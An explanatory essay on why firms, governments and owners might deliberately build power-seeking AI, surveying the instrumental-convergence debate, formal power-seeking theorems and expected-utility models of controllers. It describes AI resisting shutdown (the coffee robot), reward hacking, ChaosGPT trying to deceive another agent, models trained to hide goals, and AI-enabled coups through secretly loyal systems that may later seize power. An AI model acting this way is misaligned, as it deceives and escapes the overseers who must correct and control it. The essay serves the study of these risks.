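# Why people who control AI might build systems that seek wealth or power

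## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A power-seeking AI is an AI system that works to gain or keep wealth or power, either because somebody gave it that goal or because wealth and power help it achieve another one. Much of the writing on such systems is about whether they could arise by accident and escape the control of the people in charge. But a company, government or private owner may also benefit from deliberately building a power-seeking AI, even if nobody involved values wealth or power for its own sake. Whether the builder benefits depends on its preferences, rivals and constraints.

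Sceptics see no reason why anyone would build a machine that wants to dominate. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argue that people tend to conflate intelligence with dominance because, among primates, intelligence helped individuals rise in the group, and rank helped them reproduce. Intelligence, as they define it, is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and it does not supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection built it into them. Zador and LeCun conclude that AI systems, which never went through natural selection, have neither that instinct nor the impulse to dominate that grows out of it.

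They cite other clever animals as evidence. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Two species are a small sample, but they are enough to show that a clever animal can lack the drive to dominate, which is all the argument requires.

### The 2019 debate

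LeCun posted the article online, and several well-known researchers discussed it in the comments. The exchange is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Elliot Olds, a commenter, replied that the worry had never depended on instinct. He argued that a capable system with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market will resist shutdown, because it can't make money while it is off, and will try to become more powerful, because power helps it make money. This is an example of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a few intermediate goals, such as survival and power, serve a very wide range of final goals.

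Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered a toy model in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A nearby human has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell observed that the best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot any hatred or desire for power.

Suppose, for illustration, that the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability 0.01. A robot that leaves the human alone has an expected reward of 0.99. Pressing the button raises that to 1, so the robot presses it, and would do so for any probability above zero as long as pressing had no downside. Zador objected that there is a downside, because people retaliate. If pressing brings a 5 per cent chance that somebody stops the robot, the expected reward falls to 0.95, and the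 robot does better to leave the human alone. LeCun objected to the reward. If it also subtracted 10 for harming a person, pressing would yield −9. Russell answered that changing the problem does not invalidate his original result. That is true, but it leaves open which version of the problem builders will actually set.

LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. Its makers could add new terms to the objective when bad behaviour appeared, he said, any machine is open to physical attack, and a second machine designed only to neutralise the first would win. But he relied most on the builders' good sense, saying one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards.

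That is a claim about people, and much of the thread debated it. The computer scientist Francesca Rossi asked why we would build machines that are not aligned to our values. Richard Mallah pointed to strong social and economic pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough. Russell answered that people build such machines all the time, such as social media systems that choose content to maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because the company had first put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. This is the most useful example in the exchange, though neither man drew the obvious lesson from it. Facebook's engineers were not stupid, and they presumably chose to maximise clicks because clicks made money.

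Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that some versions of the point about evolution fail to address the reply that power is useful for many goals. He finds it more persuasive that developers might train power-seeking away fairly easily if they tried, since evolution never selected against it. He also responds to the observation that most people do not chase power. Few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, he says, because the returns to the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

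The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives the claim a mathematical form in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events. From each point, the agent can reach a certain set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes), and a larger set means more power. Tarsney then supposes that the agent's goals are random. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and some besides, the agent is more likely to take the branch with the larger set. If the larger set surrounds the smaller on every side, so that the agent could improve on any lottery in the smaller set whatever its goals, it almost certainly takes the branch with the larger set.

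But real choices usually remove some options while adding others, and Tarsney proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what such an agent will do. Agents can want different kinds of power. One that finds nearly every outcome acceptable wants protection against the few bad ones, while one that finds nearly every outcome poor wants the means to bring about its few favourites. The prediction is strongest for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much weaker for one that lives among many strong rivals. So the result supporting Russell's side is real but limited. It also depends on not knowing the agent's goals, whereas the people who build a system choose at least the goal they train it towards.

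LeCun has not softened his view since. He told Fortune that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). According to Constantin (2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*), he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test software. This explanation, too, attributes the incidents to somebody's mistake.

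Both camps in 2019 mostly treated a power-seeking machine as a mistake, and they disagreed about how easy that mistake is to make. But somebody might also build a system to seek power because they benefit from it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated the exchange, came closest to raising this possibility when he worried in passing about a human acting "greedily for their own power". Zador and LeCun also left room for it. They expected people to turn AI into weapons, and they wrote that even in the worst case the robots would remain under human command. If so, whether AI systems seek power depends heavily on what the people in command stand to gain.

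As early as 2014, Hibbard wrote in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the more likely threat was that AI would enable a small group of humans to gain power over everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a bad actor who gives AI agents ambitious goals and little supervision, because an unrestricted agent gets more done. Bengio (2023), in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, writes that even without malice, armies and competing companies may give their systems more autonomy because it makes the systems stronger.

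### Controllers, power and three cases

A controller is the person, firm or state that decides what an AI system is for and whether it runs. Several parties often share this role. For example, a laboratory trains a model, a bank licenses it and tells it what to do, and the two may want different things from it. An AI could in principle be a controller too, as in Gans (2017), *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, where a paperclip-making AI has to decide whether to switch on a stronger one.

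Power here means the ability to get resources or compliance from others, by trade, persuasion, law or force. Money is its most familiar form. This definition is narrower than Tarsney's, which also counts better information or mere survival as power, and it is closer to what owners and governments compete for.

An AI can meet the definition of power-seeking without having feelings or urges. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise treats power-seeking as a tendency to keep options open and gather resources, rather than a human-like desire for dominance. The standard illustration, which Carlsmith also uses, is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, because that control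 decided who won.

Three cases need separating, and the difference between them lies in what the controller wants.

In the first case, the controller asks the system to seek wealth or power. For example, the owner of Olds's trading system tells it to make as much money as it can, so it is following instructions when it accumulates money.

In the second case, the controller asks for something else and tolerates power-seeking as a side effect. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines a company that tells an AI agent to design its next car model. To let the agent carry out its plans, the company may give it bank accounts, control over other AIs and the authority to hire and fire. Suppose the agent then keeps seeking bigger budgets and more staff. The company wanted only a car, but it may tolerate this behavior if the car arrives sooner.

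In the third case, the system seeks power against the controller's wishes. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and should supply two towns, but has a faulty objective that leads it to supply only one during certain storms. This failure is harmful but not yet power-seeking. It becomes power-seeking if the system breaks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists when engineers try to take it off the grid.

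Power-seeking is tolerated when a designer thinks it likely that a system will seek power in unwanted ways and deploys it anyway. Carlsmith classes this as "unintended", though he concedes that the choice is not particularly principled. For a study of controllers, it is better to separate this case from those where the behaviour surprises the designer, because a designer who foresees it and goes ahead has weighed it against some benefit, and one can ask what that benefit was.

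A system can also move from one case to another. If the trading system, built to make money for its owner, starts shifting its profits into accounts the owner cannot reach, it becomes the owner's rival. This danger underlies the control problem, the risk that an AI that is stronger than its controller and has different interests will take what the controller has.

### Whose incentive, and whose loss

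An instrumental incentive is a reason to want something because it helps to achieve something else. An AI and its controller can each have instrumental incentives, and these often differ. The trading system has an instrumental incentive to stay switched on, but its owner may want to be able to switch it off at any moment. The coffee robot has an instrumental incentive to press the button, but its owner has good reason not to build a robot that would. Whether anyone builds and runs a system depends on the controller's incentives, while the AI's incentives help to predict what the system will do once it is running.

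Controllers can even have an incentive to build a system that they would prefer were different. One of Carlsmith's premises is that there will be strong incentives to build capable planning systems, and he uses tables to explain what he means by "incentives". If people pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the only or the cheapest material, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants a fire and buyers would pay more for fire-resistant ones. Tolerated power-seeking works the same way, because the controller wants a capable system and accepts the power-seeking that comes with it.

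Seeking power also differs from taking it from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all go along with any topping one of them proposed. Each friend has absolute power over the order without taking any from the others. Once people want different things and will not give way, power becomes at least partly rivalrous, because I can get my outcome only if you cannot block it. The hide-and-seek agents were in that position. The hiders had no direct use for the ramps, but they learned to lock them away because a seeker with a ramp could get over their walls. The instruction "make money" permits both growing rich by selling things people want, which may leave customers better off, and growing rich by shutting out competitors, which does not leave the competitors better off.

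Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent, as when a shareholder delegates to a manager. Problems arise when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. A controller and its AI are principal and agent in this sense, though writers on AI also use "agent" for any system that plans and acts towards a goal.

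An AI is misaligned if its objectives differ from those its controller wants it to have. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation, because the behaviour is competent but serves the wrong end. By this definition, a system that enriches a ruthless owner as the owner wants is aligned, even if it harms other people.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Bengio's example is corporations that pollute and pay the fine because it is smaller than the profit. Similarly, a controller may gain from a power-seeking AI that causes a loss overall, provided that enough of the loss falls on other people.

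## The argument that most controllers gain from an AI that acquires wealth

Most people want things that money can buy, or that money at least makes easier to get. If an AI can make more money for its owner than the owner could make alone, it seems that nearly every owner should want one, whatever he or she plans to do with the proceeds. Written out in full, this argument has five premises:

1. Most ends are better served with more resources.
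2. AI systems can acquire resources.
3. An AI with an open-ended mandate to acquire resources does so better than one given fixed tasks.
4. The proceeds reach the controller.
5. The gain exceeds the cost and the risk.

A controller for whom all five hold gains from a power-seeking AI even without caring about wealth or power as such.

However, controllers can usually have a more restricted AI that only does tasks such as answering mail and pricing goods. They gain from an ambitious AI only if it leaves them better off than the restricted one would, not just better off than having no AI.

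### More resources, for most ends

More resources help with most goals. A larger budget helps both a charity fighting malaria and a collector of Dutch paintings.

Even if more resources would help most controllers, it does not follow that controllers will pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) separates two claims that writers on AI often treat as one: that money and power would help agents with a wide range of goals, and that such agents will pursue them. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He is writing about AI systems, but the same holds for their owners, who can agree that a fortune would be useful and still not want an AI that would acquire it.

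Some preferences are also satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies them fully, or nearly so. Somebody who wants to pay off a house and retire has a use for the first million and very little for the tenth. Other preferences have no such limit. A person who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible can use almost any sum, and so can a person who wants to stay richer than the neighbours, since the neighbours may get richer too.

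It is also fairly safe to assume that AI systems can acquire resources for a single owner, though how well current systems do this is a question for experiments. It is less safe to assume that they can do it for all owners at once. A trading program earns money by spotting mispriced shares before other traders do. If every fund buys the same program, the mispricing disappears and each fund loses the advantage it paid for.

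### Carlsmith on the incentive to build agents

The third premise, about open-ended mandates, is more doubtful. The best-known similar premise, from Carlsmith's report, is that there will be strong incentives to build what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as science, hacking or business strategy. It makes and carries out plans based on a model of the world, and that model is good enough for the system to work out what it could do with more power. For example, it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

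Carlsmith gives three reasons why people would build such systems, the main one being that they are useful. Creating and selling a product, running a research programme and winning a political fight all involve choosing actions by their likely results, often in situations too new for trial and error, so an AI that cannot choose actions this way can do only part of the job. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says that people want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than a machine that gives excellent stock tips.

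His second reason is that even if a thousand tasks need no planning, the most efficient way to automate them may be to train one general planner that can learn new tasks from a few examples. That planner would probably have strategic awareness too, because a model that learns from large amounts of internet text also learns a lot about the world and its own place in it.

The third reason is that planning may arise without anyone designing it. A system trained hard enough to predict text might start making plans internally because planning helps it predict, and its designers might not be able to tell. Several simple systems might also together behave like an agent, even if nobody designed them to.

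Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness, and he would be substantially reassured to learn that APS systems are not uniquely useful. He also gives reasons to think they may not be. Translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to require planning. Specialised systems may need less understanding of the wider world, just as a factory worker can do the job without knowing the company's strategy. He adds that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities AI will need for a task based on how humans do it.

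In one of Carlsmith's cases, a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system proposes plans, and another predicts their effect on earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of the four is trying to maximise the company's earnings, but together they plan strategically. The company can also have people do one of the steps, such as the legal and ethical check. Carlsmith suspects that this safeguard would come under pressure as the machines got faster, because the people would slow the process down.

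He puts the probability of strong incentives at 80 per cent if APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070. He gives that condition a 65 per cent probability, so the joint probability is 52 per cent. Most of the 20 per cent he leaves for weaker incentives covers the possibility that planning combined with strategic awareness is not that useful, and that modular or specialised systems do the work instead.

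Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked people to review the report. Eleven reviewers gave a figure for this premise, and their median was also 80 per cent. Thorstad gave the lowest figure, 20 per cent, and wanted a clearer account of what counts as planning and how much strategic awareness a system would need. Ben Garfinkel gave 80 per cent but asked how much difference modular designs would make. An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team gave 50 per cent and thought that demand for machine learning might slow down. Ben Levinstein gave 65 per cent and wanted more attention to the possibility that matters most for a study of controllers, that people voluntarily hand power to AI systems.

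Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that their combined estimate for the incentives premise in May 2023 was 90 per cent, higher than Carlsmith's own. But they gave the whole chain of events leading to catastrophe only a 1 per cent chance, compared with his original 5 per cent. So people who think catastrophe is unlikely can still believe that the incentive exists.

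### From agents to power-seekers

None of these percentages measures an incentive to build a power-seeking AI. Carlsmith's definition of a planner does not require long-term or open-ended objectives. A planner can plan towards a single action and have no goals between assignments. An AI that books a trip to New York has to compare flights and think ahead, but it has no reason to keep acquiring things after it has the tickets. Demand for planners like this could be enormous even if nobody wanted planners that accumulate wealth.

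Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that people have strong incentives to create agents that can accomplish a broad set of goals, and that an agent with many goals has an instrumental incentive to acquire power. On this view, demand for broadly capable systems also leads people to build systems that have a reason to seek power.

An owner can benefit from a capable AI without letting it gain much wealth or power. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that seeking power could make AI agents harder to control, which an owner has to weigh against the gains. They also recommend the principle of least privilege, a rule from safety engineering under which an agent gets only the permissions and power it needs for its task. A firm that follows this rule can buy a very capable AI and still give it a company card with a low limit. Firms already treat people this way when they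 hire a brilliant tax lawyer to do their taxes without putting the lawyer in charge of the company.

One advantage of an open-ended mandate is that the AI can use opportunities the owner never thought of. Suppose a bakery owner tells an AI to order flour and draw up the staff rota. It will ignore a cheap lease available next door. If she tells it to increase profits by whatever means it finds, it may take the lease. The advantage grows as the AI gets better than she is at spotting opportunities.

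Checking the AI's work also becomes harder. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head, which hid the dry tomatoes, and stopped watering. Profit is harder to fake because an accountant can check the bank balance. But the balance leaves out much of what the bakery owner cares about, including her reputation and staying out of court. If she tries to list everything the AI must not do, she moves back toward giving it fixed tasks.

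I would not expect a general answer to hold for every business.

### What the theorems leave unproved

One possible argument that agents would seek power is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping one's options open. Thorstad examines their result using the example of an agent that can either enter one of two rooms, where it can still move about, or shut down permanently.

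A smaller version shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown and two of which are inside a room. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. In four of the six, the highest reward is inside the room, so the agent does best to enter it. This is because the room contains more states. Turner and colleagues prove that, in general, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller.

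Thorstad objects that counting rearrangements reveals little about what a particular agent will do. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most rearrangements favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. What an agent is likely to do depends on how it acquired its values, and the model of Turner and colleagues includes neither training nor the learning of values.

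Thorstad then uses their theorem against them. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. If we accept that conclusion, Dreamland offers an easy way to keep dangerous agents out of trouble. One could object that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this objection gives up on counting states, which is how the theorem made shutdown look unattractive.

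Thorstad also points out that wanting to keep some options open is very different from wanting so much power that humanity loses its own.

These are good objections to the idea that AI will seek power by default, but they have less force when a controller wants it to. Like Tarsney's result, the theorem leaves out the builder, who has to choose the rewards, pay for the training and live with the result, so neither the theorem nor its failure can settle whether people will build power-seekers. If anything, Thorstad's confidence in training helps the ambitious owner, because if developers can reliably teach a system good values, they can probably also teach it to make money.

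He also argues that language models understand instructions too well to follow them literally when the result would be disastrous. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and explained why. If this carries over to business, an owner could ask an AI for profit and get it without fraud. But a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent will act when it has a bank account and a quarterly target.

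### Keeping the proceeds, and getting them lawfully

An AI cannot legally own anything, so in ordinary business its earnings belong by law to the person or firm that controls it. But whoever decides to run the system may receive only part of the money. If a bank's AI makes a profit, the shareholders, the tax office and the laboratory that licensed the model all take a share. A system able to earn a fortune may also be able to keep it from its owner, a problem that Gans models formally.

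The law also gives a sensible controller reason to prefer that the money be made through trade rather than seizure. Trade is usually easier because the other party cooperates, and the controller can spend the profits openly and borrow against them. Theft requires overcoming the victim's resistance, hiding the goods and worrying about retaliation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawful AI turns a wealth of 1 into 3. An AI that is allowed to steal turns it into 4 if the police don't catch it. If they do, fines and lawsuits leave the owner with 0.5. With a 30 per cent chance of capture, the owner of the stealing AI ends up with 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.95 on average, slightly less than the 3 from the lawful AI. With a 10 per cent chance, the average rises to 3.65, and the owner does better by allowing theft.

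So acquiring wealth lawfully is the better strategy only where somebody enforces the law. Carlsmith's remark that seeking power rarely benefits people, so few do it, also depends on their circumstances. Most people are about as able as their peers, and laws, social pressure and their own ethics hold them back. An AI that no police force can trace would change those circumstances, and a government that writes its own laws was never fully subject to them.

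Where courts work, a controller would therefore normally ask for a system that makes money by trade and persuasion, stays within the law and lets its owner switch it off. Such a request is at least coherent, since Carlsmith notes that a system's objectives can specify which kinds of power-seeking are acceptable. The system would still seek power, and people other than its owner might have good reason to worry about it. The law allows a company to hire away its rivals' best staff and to lobby for a friendlier tax code. An AI that did these things better than anyone else could make its owner extremely powerful without breaking the law.

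### Four controllers and one gamble

The weakest premise is that the gain exceeds the cost and the risk. It can be false even when the other four are true, depending on how the controller values different amounts of wealth. The following example, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters.

A controller has wealth of 1. A restricted AI would certainly raise it to 2. A power-seeking AI would raise it to 10 with probability 0.8, and would otherwise leave the controller with 0.1, perhaps because the AI keeps the money. Economists describe preferences with a utility function, which gives each level of wealth a number for how good the controller considers it. For each AI, the controller multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the AI with the higher total.

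With linear utility, every extra unit of wealth is worth the same. The power-seeking AI then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 8.02, against 2 for the restricted one. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so a rich controller values an extra unit less than a poor one does. The expected utilities are then 0.8 × ln 10 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = 1.38 and ln 2 = 0.69, so the power-seeking AI is still the better choice for the controller.

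A satiable controller who needs no more than 2 gains nothing from the other 8. For this controller, the power-seeking AI scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.62, less than the restricted AI's 2. The fourth controller is strongly risk-averse, with the utility function −1/(2w²), which falls very steeply as wealth w approaches zero. The power-seeking AI scores about −10, nearly all of it from the one-in-five chance of ending up with 0.1, while the restricted AI scores −0.125.

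| Controller | Utility of wealth w | Restricted AI | Power-seeking AI | Choice | Chance of success needed to prefer the power-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | w | 2 | 8.02 | Power-seeking | above 19% |
| Logarithmic | ln w | 0.69 | 1.38 | Power-seeking | above 65% |
| Satiable at 2 | w up to 2, then 2 | 2 | 1.62 | Restricted | none is enough |
| Strongly risk-averse | −1/(2w²) | −0.125 | about −10 | Restricted | above 99.8% |

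The logarithmic controller is already cautious. Although the gamble's average payoff is 8.02, this controller values it the same as a certain wealth of about 4, which is still twice what the restricted AI offers. The controller would accept the gamble even if failure left only 0.004 instead of 0.1. But logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so if failure left nothing at all, the controller would refuse unless success were certain.

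The two controllers who refuse do so for different reasons. The strongly risk-averse controller would refuse the gamble at these odds however large the prize, because utility never rises above zero and the chance of failure alone lowers expected utility by 10. This controller would prefer having no AI, which scores −0.5. The satiable controller would take the gamble if the only alternative were to stay at 1, but refuses because the restricted AI already provides enough. If this controller needed 2.5 instead of 2, the power-seeking AI would score 2.02, slightly more than the restricted AI. Satiable preferences therefore protect against the gamble only when a safer system comes close to satisfying them.

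Controllers can accept for unselfish reasons. A philanthropist who can save as many lives with the tenth unit of wealth as with the first has linear preferences, and on these numbers should build the power-seeking AI. Suppose, however, that other people lose 50 if the AI fails. A philanthropist who counts their losses like his own now expects 8.02 − 0.2 × 50 = −1.98 and chooses the restricted AI, while a controller with linear preferences who ignores those losses still expects 8.02 and builds the power-seeking one.

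## Controllers who want dominance over other people

Some controllers go beyond selfishness and count other people's losses as gains. A man who wants to be the richest person in the country gets closer to that goal when a rival goes bankrupt, and a government that wants to dominate its region benefits when its neighbour's economy shrinks.

Economists call a desire to have more than other people, regardless of the absolute amount, or to rule them, a positional preference. Growth can make everyone richer, but it can't satisfy everyone's positional preferences, because not everyone can be richer than everyone else and a ruler needs people who obey.

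Positional preferences also make bargains harder to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals own 50 each. A fight would destroy 40 and give the winner the remaining 60, and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 30 from fighting. If they care only about how much they own, both prefer any split of the 100 that leaves them more than 30 each. Even if both are overconfident and put their own chances at 55 per cent, each expects 33, and many splits would still give both of them more than that.

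Now suppose each rival cares only about his share of whatever exists, and values every percentage point equally. Fighting gives him an even chance of owning everything, which is worth as much to him as owning half for certain. The destruction doesn't deter him, because it doesn't reduce the winner's share. The only split both would accept is an equal one. If each thinks he has a 55 per cent chance of winning, no split will satisfy both, because each demands 55 per cent. Doubling everyone's wealth wouldn't change this, because their shares would stay the same.

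Most people are presumably less extreme. Someone who values his own gains in full and subtracts half of his rival's would accept a deal that gives each of them 10, which he values at 10 − 5 = 5. He would refuse a deal that gives him 10 and his rival 30, which he values at 10 − 15 = −5, even though it would make him richer.

Fast growth can make the rivalry worse. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, one that starts 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if the growth rate keeps rising, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose an economy's size is 1 divided by the number of years left until some date, and the follower runs one year behind the leader. When the leader has ten years left, the two economies are 1/10 and 1/11, so the leader is 10 per cent larger.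 When it has one year left, they are 1 and 1/2, so the leader is twice as large.

### The obedient general and the ambitious one

A controller who wants to dominate others could order either an AI that obeys its owner and gathers power for them, or an AI that seeks power for itself.

A ruler faces a similar choice when appointing a general. An obedient general will hand over a province he conquers, while an ambitious one may keep it or use the army to take the throne. If both are equally good at war, the ruler should choose the obedient one, because the other's ambition doesn't benefit the ruler. A ruler who cares about rank has even more reason to do so, since a usurper would rank above him.

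The choice is harder if the ambitious general is better at winning. Suppose he has a 90 per cent chance of beating an invader, the obedient general has a 60 per cent chance, and the ruler loses everything if the invader wins. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the ambitious general seizes the throne after his victory, the ruler has a 45 per cent chance of keeping it (0.9 × 0.5), so he should choose the obedient general, who gives him a 60 per cent chance. The ambitious general is the better choice only if the chance of betrayal is below a third.

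But if the obedient general needs another year of training, and the delay cuts his chance of winning to 0.3, the ruler should tolerate any chance of betrayal up to two thirds. If no obedient general exists, and a ruler without a general survives with probability 0.1, he should tolerate a chance of almost 89 per cent. These figures depend on the threat of invasion, without which the ruler has no need to risk betrayal.

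Political scientists have studied this problem in real autocracies. Gehlbach describes a model he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the agent can try to become the principal by staging a coup. It builds on work by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin on the trade-off dictators face between loyalty and competence. Paine adds in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can betray a ruler by standing aside while an uprising removes him. Competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little reason to save the old one. Paine concludes that rulers put competence first only in narrow circumstances, because a competent army is reliably loyal only when the rebels threaten the whole elite. An ambitious AI might likewise stand aside if it expected the next owner to keep it running.

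The comparison with generals is imperfect. A general may fight harder because he hopes for land and glory, whereas developers may be able to train an AI to work just as hard for someone else's goal. If so, a controller would gain nothing by making the AI ambitious. But a new AI model is harder to judge by its record than a general is, because it has had few chances to betray anyone. A controller who asks for an obedient AI may therefore get an ambitious one without knowing it.

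At least one person has deliberately asked an AI system to seek power, though apparently as a stunt. In April 2023, a user of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model break a goal into tasks and carry them out, created a version called ChaosGPT. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that its assigned character was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". According to VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, its goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and the user set it to run until it succeeded.

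ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It asked another AI agent for help with the research. When that agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT tried to deceive it, failed, and went back to searching. By the time VICE reported on ChaosGPT, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

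The system was too weak to do harm, and its user had hardly tried to restrain it. The stunt is poor evidence that anyone really wants a machine to rule the world, but it shows that some people will give an order when all they could gain is amusement or attention. A forecast that assumes every controller weighs risks against benefits will miss these people.

### Replacing the people a ruler needs

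A controller who weighs costs and benefits will usually want obedient AI systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use such systems to take over a state. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A ruler who can replace these people with AI systems no longer needs their support.

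The AI might be openly loyal to a leader. For example, an army under pressure to automate might train its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots may then carry out an illegal order from the head of state that soldiers would have refused. A coup doesn't require automating the whole army, because a few troops can be enough if the others stay out of it. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

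The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could order the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to its successor, until the army bought one of these systems. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it. But Davidson and colleagues concede that such deception is still basic and easy to discover, and that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would currently be very difficult. They expect this to become easier once AI has replaced the employees who might notice.

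Even if governments and armies never adopt such systems, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company in 2030 will have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second, and one by Carlsmith that a human brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, these figures imply that the company could run between a million and ten billion copies at once. This range is very rough, but even at the low end, one person might control a million AI workers that run day and night.

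It is uncertain whether access will become that concentrated. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading AI projects. But they mention a dataset in which the most expensive models came from four groups between 2000 and 2020, and from more than twenty since then.

Their whole argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. The routes that depend on loyalty also require governments and armies to use such AI widely. The argument does not assume that there is only one leading company, that the country is already a dictatorship, or that AI reliably does what its makers want.

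They also make no claim about how many people would seize power if they could. They think the most plausible culprit starts out wanting much less. In one of their scenarios, Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a US government AI project, fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. He makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself, and later orders combat robots to surround the White House. Distrust of whoever would otherwise rule is enough to start Reeves on this course, even if he has no desire to rule people himself.

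### Whether the coup leader stays in charge

A coup leader who relies on AI has to trust it more than most rulers have trusted a general. One commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that the leader can't easily use people to monitor the AI, because most people oppose what he is doing. If the AI is only pretending to be loyal, Davidson and colleagues think the coup might succeed for a while before the AI takes power for itself.

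They also list a plan in which somebody releases an AI that seeks power on its own and later hands that power back to its owner, though they make no claim about how plausible this is. The owner would be relying on the AI to give up the power, with no way to force it to do so once it had won.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) extends this doubt to dictators already in office. It argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run because autonomous systems could act against the regime and the workers they replace will be disaffected. The first reason holds only if the regime fails to make its AI loyal. If the AI is loyal, the second reason is also much weaker, because an angry crowd is less of a threat to a ruler whose AI police cannot change sides.

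Some readers of the LessWrong post suggested that a coup might do more good than harm. If a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it, a coup that ruled out an AI takeover would be an improvement whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10 per cent. One reply was that coups will tend to succeed when AI obeys its owner, and an AI takeover was unlikely in those cases anyway. If the chance of an AI takeover is 30 per cent overall but only 5 per cent in those cases, the coup would destroy 10 per cent of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 5 per cent.

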